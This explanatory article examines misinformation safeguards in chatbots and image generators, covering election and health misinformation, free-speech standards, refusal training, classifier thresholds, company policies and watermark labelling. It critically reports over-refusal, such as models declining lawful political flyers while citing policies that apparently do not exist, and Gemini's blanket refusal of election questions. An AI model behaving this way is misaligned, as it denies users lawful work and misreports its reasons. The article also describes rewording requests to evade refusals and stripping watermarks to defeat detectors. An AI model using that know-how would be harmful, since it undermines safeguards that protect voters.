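# Misinformation safeguards and free expression in generative AI

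## What are misinformation safeguards, and whose speech do they affect?

Misinformation safeguards are limits or labels that developers of chatbots and image generators put on what their systems produce, so that fewer people come away with false beliefs. A model may refuse a request or redirect the user to an official source, such as a state election office. Other safeguards include hidden filters that check finished images before users see them, and visible notices that AI made an image. Much of the argument about safeguards concerns elections and health, where a wrong answer can keep someone from voting or getting treatment.

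Private companies design these safeguards and decide how strict to make them. Civil-rights and voting-rights groups want many of the safeguards tightened, while free-speech groups object that they block things people have a right to write and read. Both complaints can be fair about the same chatbot, because it can give the wrong voter registration deadline and also refuse to write a lawful campaign joke.

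### Two different problems

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on enormous quantities of text to predict the next word. The model writes an answer by repeatedly adding a likely next word, or piece of a word. Further training makes the answers more useful and more often correct, and many chatbots can also search the web, but a likely answer can still be false. If a state moved its registration deadline last spring, most text about that deadline still gives the old date, and a web search may well return an old page. The model also chooses words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. People often call such errors hallucinations. *Speech in the Machine*, a 2023 paper from the writers' organisation PEN America, applied that word to both false and out-of-context answers.

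In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) put voters' questions to six models for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a report from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation and extremism. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the date of Election Day as November 4 instead of November 3. DeepSeek's V4 Pro based a fifth of its English answers on past election cycles. In cases like these, the system misinforms its own user. The user wants accurate information and the developer wants to provide it, so the useful safeguards are those that improve the answer or refer the user to a better source.

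Using AI to deceive other people is a different problem. Suppose a user asks an image generator for a photograph of a local polling place with chained doors and a "closed" sign, then posts it to a neighbourhood group on election morning. The system has done what the user wanted, so making the model more accurate would not help, and a more convincing picture would do more harm. The developer has to refuse the request, block the image, or mark the file so that others can trace its origin. To refuse sensibly, the developer also has to guess the user's purpose, because a film-maker, a teacher preparing a lesson on fake news and a man trying to keep his neighbours from voting may all type the same words.

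The two problems overlap. A volunteer may copy a chatbot's wrong deadline onto five hundred leaflets in good faith. Outsiders can also deceive users through a chatbot. De la Fuente and colleagues cite earlier work by their institute on "data voids", topics with little authoritative information, where hostile actors can sway a chatbot's answers. In those cases someone is lying, but the user still asked an honest question, and better sourcing is still the obvious remedy.

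### How many people ask

About half of American adults (49%) used AI chatbots in February 2026, according to a Pew Research Center survey reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop, et al., 2026). In 2024, a third did, though Pew worded the question differently then. One in five adults used chatbots for medical advice, and 13% used them for news. More adults (60%) read the AI summaries that appear above search results, and some of them may not think of this as asking an AI.

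The numbers are smaller for elections, and they depend a good deal on the question. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of adults told Pew in mid-October 2026, three weeks before the midterms, that they were using chatbots for information about the elections. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives figures from a poll taken a few weeks earlier by AP-NORC, the polling centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In that poll, 21% had used AI or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, 12% to learn how to vote and 10% to learn how to register. Pew's figure is the better guide to actual use because Pew asked what people were doing at the time.

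Among the 8% of U.S. adults who use AI chatbots for election information, 76% looked for candidates' positions, 71% checked claims they had met elsewhere, and 40% asked about registration, polling places or voting by mail, according to a local news report on Pew's survey (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). That last group is about 3% of all adults, or eight or nine million people out of roughly 270 million. The 40% figure is based on 427 respondents and has a margin of error of nearly six points. The need for such help may be growing. A survey by AP-NORC (2026) found that the share of adults who think it is easy to find out how to register had fallen from 71% to 63% in two years.

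Health is the bigger use. The health-policy research organisation KFF found in *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) that 32% of adults had asked a chatbot about health in the past year. A May poll (KFF, 2026) found that 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024, and that 44% of adults had little or no confidence that they could tell true health information from false when it came from a chatbot. Nearly a fifth of those who used AI for health said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason, and about as many cited not having a regular provider. A chatbot that only tells these users to ask their doctor gives them little help.

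### What counts as misinformation

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent of the person or system that gives it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone makes or spreads in order to deceive. Some writers use "misinformation" only for innocent errors, but the wider sense is more convenient for AI, because a chatbot's false answer can make a voter miss a deadline even if the chatbot had no intent to deceive.

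Satire can become disinformation without any change to its wording. A comedian might have a chatbot write that the governor is moving Election Day to February so that the pollsters can have a rest. The sentence is false, but it is neither misinformation nor disinformation, because nobody offers it as fact and few readers would take it as one. If someone then crops out the comedian's name and reposts the text as news, the same text becomes disinformation. The chatbot's developer sees only the original request and cannot know where the text will end up.

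An honest mistake is easier to classify. The volunteer with the five hundred leaflets had no bad intent, so the leaflets are misinformation rather than disinformation. A safeguard built to look for bad intent will miss them.

The definitions help least with disputed scientific claims, because somebody has to judge whether a claim is false. In March 2020 the World Health Organization told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne, and it later changed its position. A filter that enforced the original advice would have blocked people who turned out to be right. So a claim that competent researchers still dispute is not misinformation merely because an agency rejects it. But presenting such a claim as settled, whether as true or false, misleads people about the state of the evidence.

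A true statement can also mislead. "Voting machines failed across the county this morning" may be accurate but still leave people thinking they cannot vote if the writer omits that poll workers switched to paper ballots within minutes. That is misinformation under the definition, and disinformation if the omission was deliberate. Chatbots regularly produce the unintentional kind, which checking each sentence for accuracy would not catch. De la Fuente and colleagues needed a separate category for answers that were correct at their core but left out a step the voter had to take, which could lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline.

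### Three interests in speech

A user is an author when a chatbot helps them produce something meant for other people, such as a leaflet, a speech or a cartoon of the mayor. If the chatbot refuses, the user can still write the leaflet by hand or try a rival product, but speaking becomes harder, especially for people who depend on the tool. PEN America pointed out that AI helps people with disabilities, among others, to express themselves. A chatbot may also refuse a request because of another country's laws. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a 2026 study by the Oversight Board, the body that Meta set up to review its content decisions, describes one such case. Google's Gemini 3 Pro declined to produce a flyer for protests against the King of Thailand and cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy, even though the researchers were sending their requests from an internet address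 in Australia.

The same user is a reader when looking for information. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on civil liberties, protects the freedom to seek and receive information as well as to impart it. A false answer about mail ballots harms the reader, and so does a refusal to discuss them. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of the Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, worry about the cumulative effect of such refusals, because certain lawful views become harder to explore and debate if the chatbots that many people rely on will not engage with them. They limit this worry to general-purpose chatbots. People do not go to a bank's customer-service assistant for information about abortion, so they lose little if it will not discuss the subject.

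Developers resemble editors. They choose the training text, write the usage policy (the published rules on what users may do) and set the standing instructions that precede every conversation. A company that wants its chatbot to stay out of party politics is making a choice about content, as a magazine does when it turns down political advertisements. On this view, a government interferes with speech whether it orders the company to loosen its rules or to tighten them. The comparison has limits because no editor at the company reads an answer before it goes out, and it is still unsettled how far the law treats a chatbot's output as the company's own speech.

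People who never use the system also have a stake in its safeguards. The neighbours who see the fake polling place did not ask for it or agree to any terms of service, and developers restrict authors mostly to protect people like them.

### Which rules bind a company

In the United States, the First Amendment restrains only governments, so a private company's chatbot violates nobody's constitutional rights when it refuses to write a lawful leaflet, even if the refusal is unreasonable. The amendment also protects the company from officials who would dictate its rules. Much of what the safeguards block is lawful because the amendment protects a good deal of false speech from government punishment.

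Human-rights law places more responsibility on companies, but it does so through the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which no court enforces directly. Under these principles, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, every business should respect human rights and deal with the harm it causes or contributes to. The Oversight Board applies them to AI developers, and points in particular to the principle that a company facing conflicting demands should look for ways to honour internationally recognised rights. The Board reads this as covering governments that demand more censorship than those rights allow.

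The standard that free-speech advocates then usually apply is the Article 19 test, the treaty's own rule for when a state may limit expression. It has three parts, and a limit must pass all of them:

- **Legality.** The rule must be public, and clear enough that people can tell in advance what it forbids.
- **Legitimate aim.** The limit must serve one of the aims that the treaty lists: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
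- **Necessity and proportionality.** The limit must be needed to achieve that aim, must be the least restrictive means that would work, and must not cost more in lost speech than the aim is worth.

A developer who wants to justify a limit on false claims has to say what the falsehood damages, because preventing falsehood is not itself on the list of legitimate aims. This is easy for a fake notice that a polling place has closed, which threatens other people's right to vote, or a bogus cancer cure, which threatens public health. It is much harder for a crank theory about the pyramids. Suppose a developer blocks all realistic images of polling places. Publishing the rule would satisfy the first part of the test, and protecting voters is a legitimate aim, but the rule probably fails on necessity. It would stop a county clerk from illustrating a guide for first-time voters, and a narrower rule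 against images of closures, or a label, might protect voters nearly as well.

People can reasonably question whether a company should have to meet a test written for states, since a chatbot company cannot jail anyone and its users can leave. The Oversight Board bases its answer on developers' reach. A few developers build the underlying models, other firms build thousands of products on top, and a restriction in a model can carry over into all of those products without their users knowing. That is a good argument for clear published rules, but a weaker one for telling a developer which lawful content it must produce, because the developer's interest as an editor counts against such a requirement. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues do not propose one. They accept that safeguards are necessary and ask that they be clear and proportionate.

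### Over-refusal and disparate impact

One complaint critics make about the safeguards is over-refusal, which means refusing a request that is lawful and that the developer's own rules allow. If the usage policy forbids imitating a real candidate's voice and the model refuses a lawful parody in that voice, the model has followed its rules, and the user's objection is to the policy. The Oversight Board found what looks like over-refusal. Some models declined to write a flyer criticising Xi Jinping or Mohammed bin Salman, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, but the same models wrote it when the leader was Donald Trump or King Charles. As far as the board could tell, no such policy existed. A user who saw only the refusal could not have known that, because a model's explanation of its own behaviour is not reliable evidence of the cause.

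A rule has a disparate impact when it is neutral on its face but burdens one group much more heavily than others, whether or not anyone intended it. The idea comes from American employment law, where the Supreme Court held in 1971 that a hiring test could be unlawful if it shut out Black applicants and was unrelated to the job. A filter that misclassifies one community's slang as abuse would have a disparate impact, even if its designers had never considered that community. Poor answers alone do not qualify, because the burden has to come from a rule. All six models that de la Fuente and colleagues tested did worse in Spanish than in English, but no rule produced that gap. If a developer responded by redirecting every voter to an English-only election website, that rule would have a disparate impact on Spanish-speaking voters.

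## How do developers stop a model from producing falsehoods?

Developers use several safeguards in sequence because no single one has enough information to distinguish a dishonest request or a false answer from an ordinary one. For example, two days before an election, a user might ask a chatbot to write a short notice telling the neighbours that their polling place has moved to the high school gym. The request would read the same whether the county had really moved it and the user was a volunteer helping out, or voting was still at the library and the user wanted to send some of the neighbours to the wrong building.

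Before the user types anything, the developer has published rules, trained the model and written standing instructions for it. A classifier may then score the request, the model may look up the polling place, and a filter may check the finished notice. If the user keeps sending dishonest requests, staff may close the account. Companies do not fully disclose how they connect these parts, but OpenAI's plain-language account of the training behind GPT-5, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, includes a diagram with roughly this sequence, from input analysis to content filtering and final processing.

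### The written rules

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid election interference and "demobilization activities", meaning efforts to keep people from voting. Anthropic's more detailed *Usage Policy* bans false or misleading information about voting procedures, content that falsely appears to come from an election authority, and deception meant to suppress turnout. Its ban on impersonation exempts clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction. Google bars "misleading claims related to governmental or democratic processes", according to text captured in July 2026 by ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms.

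A notice about the gym would break all of these rules, but only if it were false. A policy is addressed to users and doesn't include where this neighbourhood votes or who is asking. It affects what the chatbot writes only through the other safeguards, and exceptions are especially hard to build into those safeguards. According to Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, Google may permit some otherwise restricted uses for education, journalism or art, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. A human reviewer with time to ask questions could apply that exception sensibly, but a model that has only one typed sentence mostly has to guess.

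### Training the model to refuse, or to answer safely

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further in how to reply, a stage called post-training. In the older approach to safety, they rewarded the model for answering acceptable requests in full and refusing the rest.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a paper from OpenAI, show that such refusals can depend on how a request is worded. They gave o3, an OpenAI model that had learned to refuse in this way, two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the other, which was a little blunter. A dishonest user can therefore try a more innocent wording. A man who asks for help keeping his neighbours from voting will probably get a refusal, but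 he can ask for a notice about a new polling place instead.

OpenAI introduced safe completions with GPT-5 in August 2025. This method trains a model to judge whether its answer would be safe, rather than whether the request is. Trainers first give a model a request together with the safety rules that apply to it, and record its reasoning and answer. A second model removes the answers that break the rules. The model in training then learns from the remaining examples without seeing the rules, so it has to apply them from memory. It learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives.

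In the second stage the model writes answers and receives a reward for each:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The safety and helpfulness scores both run from 0 to 1. A severe violation of the rules gets a safety score of 0, and a borderline one gets a score between 0 and 1. An answer can earn its helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative.

Suppose, using invented scores, that a user wants a message telling people they can vote by replying to a text. Nobody in the United States can vote that way in a general election for Congress, so the message would score 1 for helpfulness to the user but 0 for safety, giving 1 × 0 = 0. A bare "I can't help with that" is safe but nearly useless, and might get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A reply that explains the error and offers to write a reminder about real ways to vote might get 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so training pushes the model towards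 replies like that. Because the scores are multiplied, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a safety score of zero. If OpenAI added them instead, the false message would get 1, almost as much as the bare refusal's 1.1.

A user's stated purpose still matters. Under OpenAI's rules on wrongdoing, the model should decline when a user says they intend to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be acceptable.

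To test the method, Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's rules, rated 90% of the safe-completion answers as safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version's answer more helpful in 30%. Automated grading also favoured safe completions, but partly because its scale gave any flat refusal the lowest of four marks for helpfulness. The human comparisons are better evidence because the reviewers were free to prefer a refusal.

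None of these tests covered falsehoods about elections. The roughly 9,000 requests in the automated tests concerned illicit activity, erotic content, hate speech and private data, and the human reviewers looked only at illicit activity. The method suits dangerous instructions because they usually become less dangerous with less detail. A lie can remain harmful even when it is vague. "Our polling place has moved" is less detailed than a notice with the gym's address, but it could still keep someone from voting. The safety score also measures whether an answer obeys a written rule, and that rule does not contain the county's list of polling places. So this kind of training should help most with claims that are false everywhere, such as the claim that people can vote by text, and much less with claims whose truth depends on the county and the week.

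Researchers have continued to work on better refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that leaves unchanged what a model refuses but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives to the reply. Someone whose lawful request is wrongly refused would still not get the text, but might get something usable. The explanation may be unreliable, since the Oversight Board found that models cited policies that did not seem to exist.

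### Standing instructions

Developers can give a model standing instructions, called the system prompt, which it reads together with the user's message. Because the system prompt is only text, a developer can change it much faster than retrain the model, so it is useful when events move quickly. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports that when France called a snap election that summer, the company's chatbot Claude could not give accurate information about the new date because its training data ended in April. Anthropic changed the system prompt and an on-screen banner to make clear how recent Claude's information was.

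A quick edit to the system prompt can also do damage. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, temporarily ignored sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to *Grok blocked results saying Musk and Trump ‘spread misinformation’*, xAI's head of engineering said an employee had changed the system prompt. Users noticed the instruction, but if they hadn't, readers would have had no obvious way to know that these sources were being left out.

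For the polling-place notice, a system prompt can tell the model to be careful with voting information, but the developer writes it in advance and it is the same for every user. It may also be absent. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) explains that the company's system prompts include instructions on political neutrality in every conversation on Claude.ai, its own site. Other firms that build products on Claude write their own instructions. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that when testers found errors in Claude's voting answers in 2026, Anthropic replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The testers said they got comparable results on the web version.

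### The classifier and its threshold

A classifier is a separate model that scores a request or an answer for signs of a forbidden use. A classifier that reads the whole conversation might give the polling-place request a high score if the user had just asked which nearby precincts favour the other party. If it reads only the request, it can do little more than estimate how often such requests are dishonest. According to Anthropic's policy, being blocked "does not by itself indicate a violation".

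The developer has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system blocks a request. In a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 requests about elections, 1,000 are attempts to deceive. At a lower threshold, the classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the other requests. At a higher threshold, it catches 80% and wrongly flags 0.1%.

| | Lower threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
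| Deceptive requests stopped | 950 | 800 |
| Deceptive requests missed | 50 | 200 |
| Acceptable requests blocked | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of blocked requests that were deceptive | 9% | 44% |

If one request in every 1,000 is deceptive, and a classifier catches 95% of deceptive requests but wrongly blocks 1% of acceptable ones, about ten out of every eleven requests it blocks will be acceptable. These false positives outnumber the correct blocks because acceptable requests are so much more common than deceptive ones. If only 100 of a million requests were deceptive, the same classifier would block 95 of them, along with 9,999 acceptable ones.

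The lower threshold stops 150 more deceptive requests but also blocks 8,991 more acceptable ones, or about 60 for each extra deceptive request stopped. A blocked volunteer can write the notice by hand in five minutes, while a false notice could send dozens of people to the wrong building. But someone who wants to deceive them can also write the notice by hand, so blocking a single notice achieves less than one would think from the table. The case for a low threshold is stronger when AI adds a lot to what a deceiver could do alone, as with a convincing photograph or ten thousand personalised messages.

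No company publishes the figures needed to fill in this table for its own product, but Anthropic's 2024 review suggests that deception is rare. Elections came up in less than 1% of conversations on Claude.ai, and a small proportion of those conversations broke the rules. Most of the violations involved campaigning, which Anthropic banned at the time even when it was honest. The company took about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide that year, though it could count only the abuse it noticed.

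A developer can also respond to a high score with something milder than a block, such as a link to the election office or a slower second check. If a second check blocks 95% of the deceptive requests flagged at the lower threshold and releases 90% of the acceptable ones, the two checks together stop about 900 deceptive requests and block 999 acceptable ones. They stop more deceptive requests than the stricter threshold does, while blocking the same number of acceptable ones. This works only if the second check uses information that the first lacked, such as the county's current list of polling places.

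### Gemini's silence in 2024

Google once used a much cruder rule. In December 2023 it announced that it would restrict the types of election questions its chatbot Bard and its experimental AI search would answer, "out of an abundance of caution", according to a tracker of companies' promises by Just Security, a law and policy site. Google restated the policy after renaming the chatbot Gemini, ahead of elections in India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to CoinGeek, a trade site.

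If such a rule applied to every election question, it would block all 1,000 deceptive requests in the example, along with all 999,000 acceptable ones. Refusing to give any registration deadline kept Gemini from giving a wrong one, but also from giving the right one. Google could defend the restriction more easily than most companies could have, because anyone Gemini turned away could use Google's ordinary search engine. The restriction still made little sense for harmless questions, such as what a primary is.

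Google has since largely changed course. In June, Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, found that Gemini and AI Mode, a chatbot-like version of Google's search, were answering election questions, although the default search page still left out AI-written text on elections. In September, Richardson (2026), who runs trust and safety at Google, announced in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* that the company was rolling out election tools in the Gemini app, AI Mode and the AI summaries in search. The tools provide polling places and registration deadlines from state and local governments and from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan voting-information organisation, and live results from the Associated Press. Richardson did not promise that Gemini would answer every election question. Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI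 for Election Help*, described Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude as all becoming more open to questions about the midterms.

### Looking the answer up

A model that checks a current source can find out whether the polling place has moved, which training and classifiers cannot do. If the county's list still shows the library, the chatbot can tell the user, and the volunteer avoids an embarrassing mistake. The dishonest user already knows the notice is false, but the list gives the model a good reason not to write it.

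OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on Democracy Works, in different ways. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes an integration that adds registration rules, deadlines and voting locations to ChatGPT's answers, with links to official sources. Democracy Works compiles the information with state and local election officials and monitors it for changes. OpenAI also licenses live vote counts from the Associated Press for the United States and Brazil. These counts matter on election night, when a model's training data don't include the results and false claims of victory may be circulating.

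Anthropic's approach leaves more to the user. When someone on Claude.ai asks about registration, polling places, election dates or ballots, a banner links to TurboVote, a service from Democracy Works. Claude also writes its own answer, often after a web search. The banner is inexpensive and hard to get wrong, since the model can't garble the official information. But the user has to click the link, and a wrong answer can remain on the screen beside it.

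A lookup helps only if something triggers it. In Anthropic's tests, Claude searched the web for most but not all questions about the midterms. OpenAI says its voting data appears when people ask about voting and registration, but it is less clear whether a request to write a voting notice for the neighbours would trigger it. Democracy Works is a better source than a possibly outdated web page, but an error in its data could now reach users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude at once.

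These arrangements also took time. Axios' *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections* reported OpenAI's partnerships in May 2026. OpenAI announced that the Democracy Works integration was live in the United States on October 20, after the registration deadline had passed in some states. In 2024, ChatGPT had handled the same kind of question by directing users to CanIVote.org, a site run by state election officials.

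### After the answer is written

An output filter checks the words that the neighbours would read, so it can catch a notice that the model has made to look like an official letter from the county. If the notice is plain and friendly, the filter cannot determine from the text alone whether the gym is the right place. Chatbots also usually display an answer as the model writes it, so a filter that checks finished text has to delay the answer or withdraw it after the user has begun reading.

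Images are easier to filter in one respect, because a realistic picture of a polling place with chained doors is a warning sign in itself. OpenAI now responds to such requests with a cartoon-style picture, and Google says it is limiting misleading election images. OpenAI's rules were broader in 2024, when it had its image generator DALL·E decline requests for pictures of real people, including candidates. Its current policy forbids using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". That wording appears to allow an obvious caricature of the mayor, which the 2024 safeguard would have blocked.

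Account enforcement relies on behaviour over time. One notice about a gym proves little, but forty notices from the same account, each sending a different precinct to a different gym, are stronger evidence of abuse. OpenAI and Anthropic have teams that investigate coordinated abuse, and both may restrict or close accounts. Google combines automated systems with human review. Under its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, it notifies users of confirmed violations, may restrict the accounts of repeat offenders, and allows them to appeal. OpenAI also allows appeals. Appeals protect honest users, but one that takes a week is too slow for a volunteer with an election in two days.

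Developers often enforce their rules after the harm is done, and a determined user can switch to another model. In January 2024 OpenAI banned Delphi, a start-up that had built a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a political group that supported him. The group reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model, according to *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*. Anyone can run such a model on their own computers, so OpenAI can't stop them by closing an account.

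### The companies' rules for 2026

The table compares six companies. It draws on their own documents and, for Meta and Microsoft, on Bernard's survey from June 2026.

| Company | Rules on election content | Voting information |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No election interference, no discouraging people from voting, no campaign messaging at scale | Democracy Works and Associated Press data in ChatGPT |
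| Anthropic | No deception about candidates or voting; honest campaign writing is acceptable | Web search, and a banner linking to TurboVote |
| Google | No misleading claims about democratic processes | Government, Democracy Works and Associated Press data in Gemini and search |
| Meta | Ban on disinformation in the policy for its Llama models | No 2026 plan for its chatbot by June |
| Microsoft | No election update for 2026 by June | Earlier partnerships to show reliable sources in Bing |
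| xAI | No election clause; general bans on impersonation and forgery | Pointer to Vote.gov added to Grok in 2024 |

OpenAI's ban on campaign messaging is the most restrictive of these rules and covers true statements as well as false ones. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibit generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A school-board candidate may have ChatGPT polish a speech she will give herself, suggest slogans or summarise a poll. She may not have it write fifty versions of an email for fifty groups of voters, even if she reads each one before it goes out. She also may not use it to decide which voter gets which message, or to run a chatbot that talks to voters. The rule applies to ordinary supporters as well as official campaigns. OpenAI also refuses political advertisements.

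This would be far too broad as a rule against misinformation, since an accurate email about school budgets deceives nobody. OpenAI defends it by saying that limits on some campaign uses give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. That is a reasonable concern when software can produce a different appeal for every voter. But the rule probably hurts small campaigns the most, because a well-funded candidate can hire people to write fifty emails. The rule is also hard to find, because the main usage policy bans "political campaigning" without qualification and only the linked help page explains that many campaign tasks are allowed. Bernard noticed a similar mismatch between the formal policy and OpenAI's election announcement.

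Anthropic, which used to prohibit all campaign content, has moved the other way. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) reports that users complained the ban also blocked policy research, civic education and political writing. Since September 2025, the company's bans have focused on deception, disruption of elections and the targeting of voters. In its 2026 tests, Anthropic counts creating campaign content among the legitimate requests that Claude should fulfil. So the candidate's email may be acceptable on Claude but forbidden on ChatGPT.

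The policies that OpenAI and Anthropic now display took effect after the November 3 midterms. OpenAI's dates from November 20, and its list of changes doesn't mention campaigning. Anthropic's dates from November 12, according to ConductAtlas. Judging how the companies handled the midterms requires looking at the earlier versions.

Meta published an election statement for 2026, but Bernard found that it covered advertising, labels and influence campaigns on its social networks and gave no information about safeguards for the Meta AI chatbot. The omission is notable because Meta's Muse Spark model twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. Microsoft made several promises before the 2024 election and joined Google, Meta, OpenAI and others in an accord to take "reasonable precautions" against deceptive election content, with specific steps through 2024. Bernard found no update from Microsoft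 for this cycle. Both companies may have safeguards they have not described, but users and researchers cannot hold them to unpublished rules.

At xAI the rules themselves have a gap, because SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which now covers Grok, has no clause on elections or voting. It bans deceptively impersonating a real person and falsifying or "materially misrepresenting" documents, endorsements, evidence and other information. The ban on misrepresenting information could cover a false notice about a polling place, but a user would have to guess. Bernard also cites a report in the San Francisco Standard that Grok readily endorses candidates. The company has added an election safeguard under pressure before. In August 2024 five secretaries of state complained that Grok had given false ballot deadlines, and they asked for a link to CanIVote.org. Fortune (2024) reported that Grok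 then began directing users with election questions to Vote.gov before answering.

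## What do labels and watermarks achieve?

A developer that doubts a request can also fulfil it and mark the result as AI-made, which is milder than refusing because the user still gets the picture. In the month before the 2024 election, when OpenAI still declined to make pictures of real people, ChatGPT turned down more than 250,000 requests for images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris and three other politicians. Some of those users may have been planning a deception, but many probably wanted a joke or a poster. If OpenAI had marked the pictures instead, users could have had them and viewers could have judged them for themselves. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) points to the same advantage: labels tell people something they could not easily have worked out alone, and people can still choose what to look at.

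The Article 19 test allows a limit on speech only if nothing less restrictive would work. If a label protected voters as well as a refusal does, a developer would have little reason to refuse. How well a label protects voters depends on whether it stays with the picture and what viewers conclude from it.

### From the generator to the viewer

Suppose an image generator produces a realistic photograph of a town library, which is also a polling place, with chains on its doors. The company can attach provenance data, a record of how the file was made. The main standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and works roughly like this:

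1. The generator writes a short record that names the tool. The record can also include the author and any later edits.
2. The generator computes a fingerprint of the picture, a string of characters that would change if anyone altered the image.
3. The company signs the record and the fingerprint with a secret key that only it holds.
4. Anyone who receives the file can use a matching public key to check that the signature is genuine and that the picture still fits the fingerprint.

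If someone repaints the chains as a Christmas wreath, the check fails. An editing program that supports the standard can add the change to the record and sign it again. Real photographs can also carry signed records as evidence that they are authentic. But a valid signature only shows where a file came from. A genuine photograph of the library taken on a Sunday would still pass the check if someone posted it on election morning with the caption "closed today".

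The C2PA record is metadata stored in the file beside the picture, so it is easy to lose. A screenshot copies only what is on the screen, so the new file has no C2PA record. Google's SynthID watermark changes the pixels in ways that people can't see but detection software can recognise, and a screenshot copies those changes too. OpenAI now adds both marks to ChatGPT's images, because the watermark can survive a screenshot while the metadata can hold more information. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) points out that manipulating an image can still keep software from detecting the watermark.

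Someone scrolling past the library picture doesn't see either mark, so a social media platform has to read one and put a visible label on the post, such as Instagram's "AI info". Platforms also label posts when the uploader reports using AI, and YouTube introduced its own detection system in May 2026. The label is part of the post, so it doesn't carry over when someone saves the picture and posts it elsewhere.

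| Mark | What it can show | After a screenshot of the picture |
|---|---|---|
| C2PA data | The tool, and sometimes the author and edits | Lost |
| SynthID watermark | That a participating company's tool made the image | Can survive |
| Platform's label | A notice to everyone who sees the post | Lost |
| Logo in the corner of the picture | The tool | Survives until someone crops it |

Text is harder to mark. If a user copies a chatbot's false notice about a polling place onto a leaflet, the leaflet won't carry any data stored in the original file. Google seems to apply SynthID to text as well, according to Bernard, but the watermark is hard to detect in only two or three sentences, and rewording them can remove it.

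### When the mark is missing

A missing mark proves very little. The library picture might be a real photograph, a screenshot of a marked fake, a fake whose mark someone removed on purpose, or the output of a model that never marked its pictures. OpenAI acknowledges in the notes on its public checking tool that people can strip the signals, Bernard found. Other companies may have worse tools or none. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, found detectors for only six of thirteen AI companies and fooled all but one of those detectors.

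Marks are least effective against careful liars, who have the most reason to remove them. They are more useful when someone reposts a marked picture in good faith, but only if the platform reads the mark and displays a label. Auditors have tested whether platforms do this by uploading marked files.

In Indicator's first audit, in October 2025, five platforms correctly labelled 169 of 516 posts. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, from March 2026, repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) used ten tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. They uploaded the files on September 21 and checked for labels a day later. Fifteen of the 17 files carried a machine-readable mark, but the platforms labelled only 36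 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

The September results look better, especially for Instagram, but the tests used different tools and the later one was small. YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models in March, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, but missed the only OpenAI video in the September test. Some of the failures begin with the generators. Indicator found that Meta did not seem to be adding C2PA data to pictures from its own AI site, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee.

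Uploads of this kind are an easy case because nobody has tried to hide anything. To study real posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched the four platforms for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump". They examined 400 of the posts and identified 43 deepfakes, meaning manufactured scenes that a viewer could take for genuine. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) had a platform's label. With so few cases, the true rate for such posts could be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly a half. The researchers also counted only fakes they could recognise, so the total may leave out the most convincing ones. Many deepfakes reached a large audience, with a median of 160,000 views across the whole annotated sample.

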